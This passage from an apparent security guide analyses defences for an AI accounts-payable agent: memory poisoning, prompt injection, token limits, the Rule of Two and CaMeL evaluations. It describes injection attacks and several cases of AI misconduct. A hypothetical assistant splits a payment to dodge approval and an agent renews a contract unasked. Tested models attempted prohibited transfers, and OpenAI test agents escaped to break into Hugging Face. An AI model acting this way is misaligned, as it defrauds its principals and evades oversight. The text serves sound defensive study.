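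Two more recent benchmarks found somewhat lower rates. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), attacks on two agents succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and existing prompt-injection defences only partly covered them. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that answered 91–97% of questions correctly with clean memories. Poisoned memories moved 55–67% of their answers towards the attacker's goal. Memory poisoning can involve stored instructions as well as false facts, so these rates are only a rough guide to the danger from false facts alone.

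Memory sanitization, which tries to remove suspicious entries, lowered the rate in *MemPoison* to 27.3%. The rate was 8.4% for the easiest attacks and still 37.0% for the hardest. MINJA's developers had found sanitization ineffective because their planted entries contained plausible reasoning and looked harmless, as would a note about a confirmed telephone call.

*MemPoison* also found that false memories did more damage when they came from tool results or other agents than when they came from the user. This matters for the accounts-payable assistant, which gets most of its information from tools. A safer design would record where each note came from and never use a note as evidence of a supplier's bank details. The assistant would have to look for the clerk's own record of the call instead.

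### How much a second source helps

Suppose the firm also keeps suppliers' bank details in a purchasing system, and the assistant pays only if the two systems agree. As an illustration, suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief has altered the supplier's record in each system. If the two events are independent, the chance that both records are false is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that one administrator account can edit both systems, and there is a 0.5% chance that a thief controls it and has changed both records. The separate 1% risks remain. The chance that both records are false becomes

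0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51%.

The shared account makes the double failure about 51 times as likely. Under the earlier rule, the assistant should hold a $40,000 payment whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.125%. Agreement between independent systems would bring the risk well below that threshold, but when the systems share an administrator, the risk stays above it even if they agree, so the assistant should still hold the payment.

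Adding a third system under the same administrator would lower the risk only from 0.51% to 0.50%. Adding one that the administrator could not edit, with an independent 1% risk, would lower it to about 0.005%. The firm therefore gains much more from adding one source outside the administrator's control than from adding several within it.

Pandey and colleagues give a way to count sources that takes such connections into account. For each record *i*, let D_i be the set of parties or systems that an attacker could use to change it. The useful count, *m*, is the size of the smallest set X that includes at least one member of every D_i:

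*m* = min { |X| : X ∩ D_i ≠ ∅ for every *i* }.

In the example, an attacker can change the ledger record through the ledger or the administrator, and the purchasing record through the purchasing system or the administrator. An attacker can change both records through the administrator alone, so *m* is 1. If the firm also checks its bank's record of past payments, which the administrator cannot edit, *m* rises to 2.

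Sources that look independent often depend on the same system or person. Pandey and colleagues examined 450 software packages for evidence of which code repository each came from. About 16% seemed to have three independent sources of evidence: the package registry, a signed record of how the package was built, and the repository itself. But GitHub's automated system produced the build records and GitHub also hosted the repositories, so an attacker who broke into GitHub could forge both. When those two are counted as one source, no package had three. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes a test of whether agents can recognise a similar problem, in which one attacker runs an apparent institution, a news site and a forum that all support the same claim.

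The number of sources a firm needs depends on how many an attacker might control. If the attacker controls at most one, the assistant can safely pay when two independent sources agree, but must hold the payment when they disagree. With three sources, it can follow the two that agree and pay despite the false one. Pandey and colleagues show that, with up to *k* false sources, a system needs more than *k* agreeing sources to avoid a wrong payment and more than 2*k* sources in total to be sure of finding the right answer.

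In one test, five models each prepared 80 payments, using five documents for each payment. An attacker had tampered with one document in 54 of the 80 cases. When the models read all five documents together, four of them proposed the fraudulent payment in 72–100% of attacks, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. When each model read the documents separately and a program compared the answers, no fraudulent payment went through. The tampered documents contained injected instructions as well as false values, so the test does not measure the effect of false data alone. The separate readings also used the same model for all five documents, so a fault in how it reads account numbers could affect all five answers.

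Few payments come with five independent records of the supplier's bank account. Pandey and colleagues treat the account as a fact that usually has only one source, and prove that no system can safely act on a single source that an attacker might control. The firm therefore needs a trusted anchor, which is a source it assumes the attacker cannot change. They propose using two checks together. The bank confirms that the name on the account matches the supplier, and the firm confirms that the account is on a list it made when it first approved the supplier. The list is necessary because a thief can open an account under a matching name. It must be stored where the ledger administrator cannot edit it, because otherwise an attacker with the administrator's stolen login could change it.

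### Which checks add evidence

In the Workday thefts, each warning or confirmation depended on an account that the attackers already controlled. Workday emailed employees when their bank details changed, but the attackers had set up mailbox rules beforehand to delete these emails. In some cases they had also registered their own phone numbers for multi-factor authentication.

The table applies the same reasoning to the accounts-payable assistant, assuming that a thief has changed the supplier's record through the ledger administrator's account.

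| Check | What else the thief must control | Does agreement add evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger again, or have a second model read it | Nothing | No |
| Read a copy that updates from the ledger every night | Nothing, once the copy has updated | Only if the copy is older than the change |
| Email or call the supplier using contact details in the ledger | Nothing, because he can change those details too | No |
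| Read a purchasing system with the same administrator | Nothing | Very little |
| Ask the bank whether the account name matches | An account under a matching name | Some |
| Compare the account with past payments at the bank | The bank's records | Yes, if the firm has paid this supplier before |
| Call the number on the signed contract | The supplier's telephone, or the stored contract | Yes |

The firm can combine the last two checks to keep the work manageable. If the account number matches earlier payments that the supplier has confirmed receiving, the assistant pays without a call. Otherwise, it asks the clerk to call the supplier. Assuming for illustration that 5% of the 4,000 suppliers change banks each year, the clerk makes about 200 of these calls a year, or four a week. She also calls each new supplier before the first payment, because new suppliers have no payment history.

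## Limiting what a compromised part can do

The clerk's telephone calls cannot stop a thief who has copied the payments token, because he sends his requests straight to the payment provider. The firm can still limit how much he takes. The reach of a compromise is all the data and actions it opens to an attacker, and how long that access lasts. A firm can work out this reach beforehand from its own settings, though it can only guess how likely a break-in is.

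### How to calculate reach

For each credential, the firm needs to know what data a thief could read, what actions they could take, how much money or data is involved, and how long they would have. The table lists these details for the accounts-payable assistant, using the illustrative figures from earlier.

| Stolen credential | Data | Actions | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox refresh token | All mail in the accounts-payable mailbox | Send mail in the firm's name | 50,000 messages | Until someone revokes it |
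| Ledger API key | All vendor records | Change any supplier's bank account | 4,000 records, and every payment that relies on them | Until someone replaces it |
| Payments refresh token | None | Pay any account | $50,000 per payment | Up to 90 days |

Suppose the payment provider accepts ten payments an hour and nobody notices the theft for twelve hours. The thief can then take

10 × 12 × $50,000 = $6,000,000,

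or whatever the account holds, if that is less. The $50,000 limit gives little protection because nothing limits the number of payments.

Now suppose the provider refuses any payment that would bring the total for the previous 24 hours above $20,000. The thief could then take at most $20,000 in the same twelve hours. The 24-hour period should be rolling, because a limit that reset at midnight would let him take $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. The firm still has to detect the theft, because he could take $20,000 three times over an unnoticed weekend of 60 hours.

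The cap fails if the stolen credential can change it. If the payments token also covers account settings, the thief can raise the cap first, and the exposure returns to $6 million. A cap in the host's settings also fails, because the thief doesn't use the host. A cap that the provider counts separately for each access token fails as well, because the thief can use the refresh token to get a new access token with a fresh allowance. The provider should therefore apply the cap to the whole account and require a credential that no part of the deployment holds, such as the finance director's passkey, to change it.

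The cap also applies to legitimate payments, so a person has to separately approve the machinery supplier's weekly $40,000 invoice, which is twice the limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines the "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. For payments, the cap reduces this to $20,000 a day. According to the guide, approval of outgoing messages doesn't undo a sensitive read, so confidential data needs its own limit, enforced by the service that holds it. If the mail provider released at most 200 messages an hour to the connector, twelve hours would expose 2,400 of the 50,000.

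### Narrow scopes and short lifetimes

Narrowing a token's scope limits what a thief can do with it. If the firm uses one token to read the invoice folder and another to send mail, a thief who copies the first can read every invoice but can't email suppliers in the firm's name.

With narrow scopes, the assistant can do less on its own. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, points out that agents may keep working long after the user's first request, so refresh tokens and incremental authorization (requesting more scopes as tasks need them) matter more. If the assistant needs another permission at night, it has to wait until the clerk is back, so she may prefer to grant everything at the start, as the Vercel employee did with "Allow All".

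A short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. The payments access token lasts 15 minutes, so a thief who finds only that token in a log can make three payments at six-minute intervals, totaling $150,000 without the cap. A thief with the refresh token has up to 90 days. The firm could do without a refresh token for payments and have the clerk sign in each time she wants to pay suppliers, but then the assistant couldn't pay anyone while she was away.

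### Tokens bound to a key

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has standardised two ways to bind a token to a cryptographic key. Unlike a bearer token, a bound token is useless to someone who has copied it but doesn't have the key.

With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the time and the address it is contacting. The service rejects the token unless the signature matches the public key. With mutual TLS, the client proves that it holds the private key when it opens the encrypted connection.

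Either method stops a thief who finds tokens in a log or in a database that doesn't also contain the keys. DPoP would probably also have stopped the proxy in Mitiga's attack on Claude Code, because the signed statement would have contained the proxy's address and Atlassian would probably have rejected it. But malware on the client's computer might use the client's key to sign a statement with the right address. If a hardware chip holds the key, malware can use the key but can't copy it, so the thief loses access when he loses control of the computer.

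The client, the authorization server and the service must all support the chosen method. MCP's basic procedure uses bearer tokens, so a firm can't assume its connectors have this protection.

### Separate identities and token exchange

If the assistant uses the clerk's identity to access the ledger, nobody can tell from the ledger's log which edits were hers and which were the assistant's, and the firm can't suspend the assistant without locking her out. OpenAI recommends giving agents separate identities from employees. A payment provider could then apply the $20,000 cap to the assistant while letting the clerk make larger payments.

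Token exchange, another IETF standard, keeps the two identities connected. A program gives one token to an authorization server and receives another, which can name both the user and the program acting for her. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the clerk's request first produces a task token that specifies a permitted purpose. The host exchanges it for a short-lived credential that covers one service and one action. If the payment provider could include the supplier and the amount in that credential, a thief who copied it could at most repeat a payment the clerk wanted or make it early.

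A thief would gain more by stealing the means of obtaining new tokens. If he takes over the clerk's session, he can start his own task, and the resulting token will name her as the person who requested it. A log with both names helps the firm trace and revoke access afterwards, but it doesn't prove who typed the request. Li and Zhao also list as unsolved the problem of how a grant should pass from an agent to other agents it starts.

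Support for these arrangements is incomplete. OpenAI cites an IETF draft on authentication and authorization for AI agents, but describes it as an individual proposal, not a standard. Descope, which sells identity software, says that MCP's July 2026 revision left authorization mostly unchanged and that its additions largely formalised what mature servers already did. One addition requires clients to check which authorization server sent a reply. The Agentic AI Foundation says this prevents mix-up attacks, in which a client that uses several authorization servers confuses one with another and may send a sign-in code to an attacker.

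Enterprise-Managed Authorization, another addition, lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its employees may use. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's guide, dates it to 18 June and explains that the company's identity provider can grant access to every approved server at login. Auth0, another identity vendor, associates it with a feature called Cross-App Access. Administrators can withdraw access in one place, but a thief who takes over an employee's login gains access to every approved server at once.

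MCP now also lets a client identify itself by giving a web address it controls, instead of registering with each server. The authorization server retrieves a file from that address listing the client's name and permitted reply addresses. Auth0 explains that a server that trusts the domain can then trust the client. This makes it harder for an attacker to pose as a known application, unless they take over its domain.

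### A broker that keeps secrets from the model

A credential broker, such as a hosted connector platform, keeps tokens where the agent can't read them. If Okta's agent had used one, it would have had no refresh token to reveal to the attacker.

The attacker could still have asked the agent to use the token for him. The broker attaches the credential to any request the agent is allowed to make, so the broker can itself become a confused deputy. A break-in at the broker exposes all the tokens it holds, as happened at Composio. OpenAI adds that a broker can refuse to issue new tokens after an incident, but the firm still has to deal with those already issued.

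The table shows how these measures fare when an attacker controls another part of the deployment.

| Measure | Clerk's session hijacked | Connector compromised | Credential store copied | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Still limits the thief | Still limits that connector | Limits each token, but he may have many | Interrupted tasks, and scopes to maintain |
| Short lifetime | No help while the host renews tokens | No help while the connector receives new ones | Helps only if the store holds no refresh tokens | More frequent sign-ins |
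| Bound token | No help | Stops a server reusing the token elsewhere, but not a client that has the key | Holds if the key is elsewhere | Support needed on every side |
| Token exchange and agent identity | The token names the clerk | Helps trace and suspend the connector | Holds if the store contains only single-task tokens | More tokens to issue and log |
| Secret broker | Hides the secrets but carries out the requests | No help if the connector receives the token | Fails, because the broker is the store | Another service to run and protect |

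### Rules at the tool call

Even a narrow payments token allows many payments the clerk doesn't want. Ordinary software can check each payment against a rule before it goes through, such as requiring the account to be on a list of approved suppliers and the amount to match an approved order. Li and Zhao propose a separate program for such checks, which could also narrow a request or refer it to a person.

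A payment rule has to cover the agent's task as well as the amount. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A rule requiring an approved order would block this payment, but it would also block an urgent repair bill if nobody had created an order for it yet.

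A rule works only if the request passes through the place that enforces it. If the host checks that the assistant is paying the right account and a compromised connector then substitutes another, only a check at the payment provider can catch the change. A thief with the payments token bypasses the host. A thief in the clerk's session still goes through the host, so the rule restricts him as long as the session gives him no access to the rule's settings or the list of suppliers. OpenAI therefore advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

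It also advises against relying on a second model to prevent something that must never happen. A reviewing model can flag a suspicious payment, but an attacker may be able to mislead it the same way as the first. A fixed comparison of two account numbers doesn't have this weakness.

Li and Zhao go further and would remove defensive training from the model, because external checks provide the guarantee and the training damages performance. The assistant should still keep that training, since a model that resists injection prevents some of the harm a payment rule misses, such as a misleading email to a supplier or fraud that fits the rule. Li and Zhao also leave open how to express a grant for a loosely defined task, and how much delay and how many wrongly blocked actions users would accept.

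*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that the system refuse by default when the origin of an instruction is unclear. This is sound for a $40,000 transfer, but for mail searches it would stop much of the assistant's ordinary work, because so much of what it reads comes from strangers.

### Approval by a person

A person can decide cases that no rule covers, but the quality of the decision depends on the information on the screen. The payment provider should send the recipient and amount directly to the clerk's phone, as it would when asking for her passkey. It can also show the name on the receiving account and whether the firm has paid that account before.

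This exposes a connector that changed the account number in transit. But if the thief changed the number in the ledger, the provider will correctly display the thief's account, so the clerk still needs the independent confirmation described earlier.

The clerk confirming a payment also has to read the screen. People who receive too many requests may start to approve them all, a problem the CaMeL paper lists among its system's limits. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Research on AI advice gives better evidence than this single anecdote. Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies in which people often accepted incorrect recommendations and explanations did not reliably make them more careful. But weighing advice is different from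 confirming a payment, so these studies don't establish how often the clerk would approve a fraudulent one.

Kasneci and Kasneci propose asking for approval less often. Low-risk actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones need confirmation with the evidence displayed, and high-risk ones need verification through an independent channel. Suppose the assistant makes 60 payments a day, 55 of them for $500 or less. If only the larger ones need approval, the clerk reads five requests a day and can give each some attention. But a thief with the payments token could make 40 payments of $500 without approval before the daily cap stopped him, which would take four hours at ten an hour.

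Programming agents make far more tool calls than that, and their developers have moved away from asking users to approve each one. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, the software decides on most actions instead of the user. This avoids approval fatigue, but the decisions again depend partly on a model.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

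A firm can also choose which abilities to combine in one agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can place an instruction in the content that tells the agent to collect the data and send it to the attacker. This theft fails if any of the three is missing.

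GitHub's MCP server combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker could file an issue in a public project, and an agent that read it could look up information in the user's private projects and publish it in a pull request. The assistant's mail connector has the same combination, since it reads both confidential mail and mail from strangers and can send messages to anyone.

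Removing the "send email" tool is not enough to stop an agent from leaking data. Willison points out that the agent can still load an image or offer the user a link with the stolen text in the web address. Vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by closing such channels in their own products, but they can't do this for a user who connects one company's mailbox to another company's web browser. Willison is also sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

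The trifecta concerns stolen data, and a thief who wants a payment doesn't need the assistant to send him any. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
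- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The accounts-payable assistant needs all three to pay an invoice by itself. Without [C], it reads invoices and the ledger and prepares payments, and the clerk releases them. Without [A], it accepts mail only from approved suppliers, but that protection fails if a thief hijacks a supplier's mailbox. Without [B], it can't open the ledger, so it can't do the job. Removing [C] is the most practical option, though the clerk has to spend some time on each payment.

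Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram for its "Agents Rule of Two" marked the combination of untrusted input [A] and the ability to change state or communicate externally [C] as safe. An agent without private data can still do harm, for instance if a stranger's message leads it to deface a public website. Meta's researchers accepted the point and changed the diagram. Meta also states that the rule does not replace limiting privileges and that users may blindly confirm warnings.

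Both rules limit what outside text can make an agent do, so they don't restrict a thief who uses a stolen token himself. They also depend on the firm knowing which inputs to distrust, and it doesn't know this when a thief controls the clerk's session or the ledger.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the data is read

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but restricts how they interact. It builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and a second, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. When the clerk asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice, CaMeL works as follows.

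1. The planning model reads the clerk's request and the list of tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the invoice, extract the amount, get the supplier's account from the ledger, pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the amount, the second model reads the invoice and returns a number. It can't call a tool or send the planner a message.
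4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes these policies as Python functions that run at the moment of the call. For a payment, the policy could require that the account number came from the ledger.

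If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox, the instruction now has no effect because the program has no step that forwards mail. The labels address a subtler attack that the dual-LLM pattern does not prevent. If the plan takes the account number from the invoice, a thief can supply his own number without changing the plan. The label shows that the number came from a stranger's email, so the policy can refuse the payment or refer it to the clerk.

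Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's steps run. If the program pays small invoices and holds large ones, a false amount determines whether an invoice is paid or held. A vague request such as "deal with my inbox" is harder for CaMeL because the planner has to plan for what the messages might require without reading them.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded when CaMeL's designers evaluated it on AgentDojo. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, and the attacker had changed the document. The designers place this case outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack.

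Garby and colleagues then ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which resemble the assistant's work. They paired each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so separating the two models should defeat it without any policy. The other 47 attacks could succeed within a legitimate plan, and a few did when policies were switched off. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 runs of the ordinary tasks (37.5%), about half as many as with policies off.

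A system called TypeGuard shows a similar drop. With its policies on, it completed 8 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, down from 15, and CaMeL completed 7. Some tasks are unsafe as the user states them, so a policy strict enough to stop the attack also blocks them.

A planner can undo the separation. In one task, CaMeL had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, its planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file had control over the tools. Attacks succeeded in two such runs.

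Garby and colleagues built an alternative agent, Randori, whose planner can declare in advance that it will trust a particular source. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed the planner's ability to declare sources trusted, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that relied on a file. An agent can't distinguish a true payment instruction from a false one in the same trusted file by tracking where the data came from.

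Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it because of a secret, but an unchanged variable stays marked as public, even though whether it changed also depends on the secret. An attacker would normally need the planner to write such a program, so this is probably more a flaw in CaMeL's guarantee than an easy way to steal data. Garby and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof that their own system prevents leaks of this kind.

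The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three agents, each with its own CaMeL interpreter, were asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

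The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model and set-up.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
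| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, so the benchmark can't measure what CaMeL adds for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the model would probably succeed more often. The case for using CaMeL with such models rests on its design, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

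On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two models. These tests used no policies, so the results don't include the effect of the restrictions that halved performance on the banking tasks.

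CaMeL also takes work to set up and maintain. The planner writes code for results it hasn't seen, so someone has to document the exact format of every tool's output. Willison worries more about the policies, which users have to write and update, and he doubts that most people can do this well. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, and notes that the programs CaMeL generates are longer than ordinary tool selections.

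How well this protection works depends on what the attacker controls. If he has the clerk's session, the planner will write the program he asks for, but a policy that accepts account numbers only from the ledger still stops him from entering his own. If he controls the payments connector, he can change the account after the policy has approved the call. A poisoned tool description may do more damage, because CaMeL treats descriptions as trusted and the planner reads them before it writes the program. If he has copied the payments token from the host's storage, he can bypass the interpreter, and only the payment provider's cap of $20,000 a day limits him.

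## How security analysis differs from alignment analysis

Security analysis examines what an attacker could do by taking over part of a deployment, while alignment analysis examines whether the model does what its developers and legitimate principals would want. The $20,000 cap would limit a thief, and it would also limit the assistant if the model began making payments nobody wanted. But the firm would have to respond differently in each case. It can revoke a stolen token, whereas a badly behaved model would carry on with a new one.

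| | Security analysis | Alignment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can an attacker reach from each part he might control? | Does the model act as its principals would want, given its inputs? |
| Unit examined | The whole deployment, including accounts, credentials and staff | The model, with its instructions and tools |
| Source of the threat | A person or program looking for the weakest point | Training or instructions that produce unwanted conduct |
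| Evidence accepted | Settings, routes to each asset, and attempted attacks | Conduct over many test situations, and records of the model's reasoning |
| What a pass means | No known route leads to a loss the firm has not accepted | Failures were rare enough in the situations tested |
| Usual remedy | Withdraw authority or add a control | Change the training, the instructions or the model |

### Average loss and worst-case loss

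The two kinds of evidence differ because they measure different things, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain. A developer who wants fewer accidents tries to reduce the average loss over the situations a model will meet. A security engineer tries to reduce the largest loss an attacker can cause. Let L(*x*) be the loss in situation *x*, D the mix of situations in ordinary use, and A the set of situations an attacker can bring about. The two quantities are then

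average loss = E[L(*x*)] for *x* drawn from D,

worst-case loss = max L(*x*) for *x* in A.

Suppose a rare invoice layout makes the assistant pay a $50,000 bill that the firm doesn't owe, and one invoice in a million has this layout by chance. The fault adds five cents to the average cost of a payment. If the firm makes 60 payments a day, it would expect such an invoice about once in 46 years. But an attacker who discovers the layout can send one immediately.

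One working attack can therefore discredit a security defence, even though one bad answer would barely change the average in an alignment evaluation. Qi and colleagues add that a safeguard attackers can bypass may still prevent accidents. Training the assistant to ask about mismatched account numbers helps catch clerical errors even if a skilled thief can get past it.

### A security review of the assistant

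A security reviewer starts with what the firm could lose: its money, the confidentiality of 50,000 messages and the accuracy of 4,000 vendor records. She lists what each credential allows its holder to do, chooses places where an attacker might start, and traces the routes from there to each asset.

Suppose the firm has two controls. The payment provider enforces the $20,000 cap, and the host permits payments only to account numbers in the ledger. The table shows part of her illustrative review.

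| The attacker starts with | Route | Effect of the controls | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability to email the firm | Injected text leads the assistant to change a supplier's account number and then pay it | The host's rule fails, because the new number is now in the ledger | $20,000 in any 24 hours |
| The clerk's session | He asks the assistant for the contents of the mailbox | Neither control covers reading | All 50,000 messages |
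| A copy of the payments token | He pays himself directly | He bypasses the host, so only the cap applies | $20,000 in any 24 hours, until someone revokes the token |
| The ledger administrator's password | He changes a supplier's account number and waits for an invoice | The host's rule fails for the same reason as with the email | $20,000 in any 24 hours, plus any larger payments that a person approves |

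The email route exposes a design mistake. The host's rule relies on the ledger, which the assistant can edit. The assistant only has to read the account number to pay an invoice, so the firm can give it a read-only key and have a person enter changes of bank details. An email could then no longer make the assistant put a false account number in the ledger. The reviewer found the mistake without testing the model, because she assumed that an injection would succeed.

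She may still miss harm that involves no attacker. Suppose the machinery supplier's $40,000 invoice arrives, and the assistant pays $20,000 today and $20,000 tomorrow to avoid waiting for approval. The money goes to the right supplier and each payment is within the cap, but the firm wanted a person to approve a $40,000 payment.

### An alignment evaluation of the assistant

An evaluator looking for this kind of behavior first writes down what the firm wants from the assistant. The assistant should pay only what the firm owes, refer large payments to a person, ask when records disagree, read no more than it needs, and report failures accurately.

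She then creates situations where behaving well is inconvenient. In one, the $40,000 invoice is due tonight and nobody is available to approve it. In another, the quickest way to find one account number is to export all 4,000 vendor records. In a third, the payment service returns an error and the clerk asks whether the supplier has been paid. She runs each situation many times with a simulated bank and records what the assistant does.

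Suppose the assistant never splits the $40,000 payment in 300 runs. If it splits the payment with probability *p* each time, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%. The evaluator can rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. If the firm receives five such invoices a week, a 1% rate would still mean one split payment every 20 weeks on average. More runs would lower this limit, but only for the situation the evaluator tested.

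The evaluation result may not carry over to real work. The clerk's mailbox will contain messages the evaluator did not imagine, sessions may last longer, and the developer may update the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including ASD's ACSC, says that agents may also behave differently under evaluation. Even a perfect score would not reduce the amount a thief with the payments token could take.

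### Misbehaviour that a control hides

The evaluator has to record blocked tool calls as well as completed ones. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) show why in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They tested two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. No attacker was involved, and the prompts were ordinary requests, some with added pressure such as an emergency or a claim of administrative authority.

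Each model received the prompts under three conditions: without tools, with tools and a bank that blocked prohibited transfers, and with tools and a bank that let them through. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of the plainest requests and 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral followed the rules in the plainest requests but broke them in 76% of the internal-adjustment requests.

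With blocking in place, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer 82% of the time when a request required arithmetic first. The simulated bank detected and stopped every attempt, which prevented the harm but also hid the attempts from any auditor who looked only at completed transfers. The firm would then have had no warning if this control later failed or the model found a route it didn't cover.

Yu and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison, between the 82% attempt rate and a 41% rate of completed violations. They conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. But the 41% comes from the condition in which the bank let violations through, so blocking cannot explain the difference. The lower rate may instead come from including runs in which violations were blocked. They report a total of 100 cases for this comparison, which matches 50 runs with blocking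 and 50 without. If 41 violations went through in those 100 cases, they all occurred in the 50 runs without blocking, and the rate there was also 82%.

Yu and colleagues also overstate their results when they claim in the abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools, because Mistral's text broke the rules in 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergencies. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were designed as stress tests, so the rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave in ordinary use.

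### Replace the model, then replace the compromised part

After an incident, the firm can ask two questions to decide whether it had a security failure or an alignment failure. The first is whether the harm would still have occurred with an ideal model. The second is whether it would still have occurred with the real model if no part had been compromised.

The ideal model must receive the same inputs as the real one, because aligned behaviour is judged on those inputs.

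| With an ideal model | With an honest part | Finding | Illustrative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm remains | Harm disappears | A security failure | A thief uses a copied token directly, as after the Composio break-in, or changes an account number in the ledger |
| Harm disappears | Harm remains | An alignment failure | The assistant splits a $40,000 payment to avoid approval |
| Harm disappears | Harm disappears | Both failed, and either change would have prevented the harm | A forged email leads the assistant to pay a stranger $2,500 |
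| Harm remains | Harm remains | Neither change is enough by itself | The clerk asks for the wrong invoice to be paid, and nothing in the records reveals her mistake |

The forged email caused harm only because someone dishonest sent it and the model treated it as genuine, so people can reasonably disagree about whether prompt injection is a failure of the model or of the system. The test identifies changes that would have prevented the harm, but it does not show how to divide the blame or which change would be easier to make.

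If the harm would still occur after either replacement alone, the firm should imagine making both. Suppose a thief uses a copied mailbox token to read a confidential contract, and the assistant also carelessly sends him the same contract. An ideal model would not stop the thief from reading the mailbox, and an uncompromised connector platform would not stop the assistant from sending the contract. Making both changes would keep the contract secret, so the firm had two separate failures, each sufficient to cause the harm. The clerk's mistaken request would still cause harm after both changes.

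### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The test is harder to apply when the agent is the intruder. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had taken control of them. OpenAI found that they were trying to obtain solutions to the test tasks and describes their behaviour as misaligned. An ideal model would have worked on the tasks by permitted means and reported those it could not solve, so replacing the agents' model with an ideal one would have prevented the harm.

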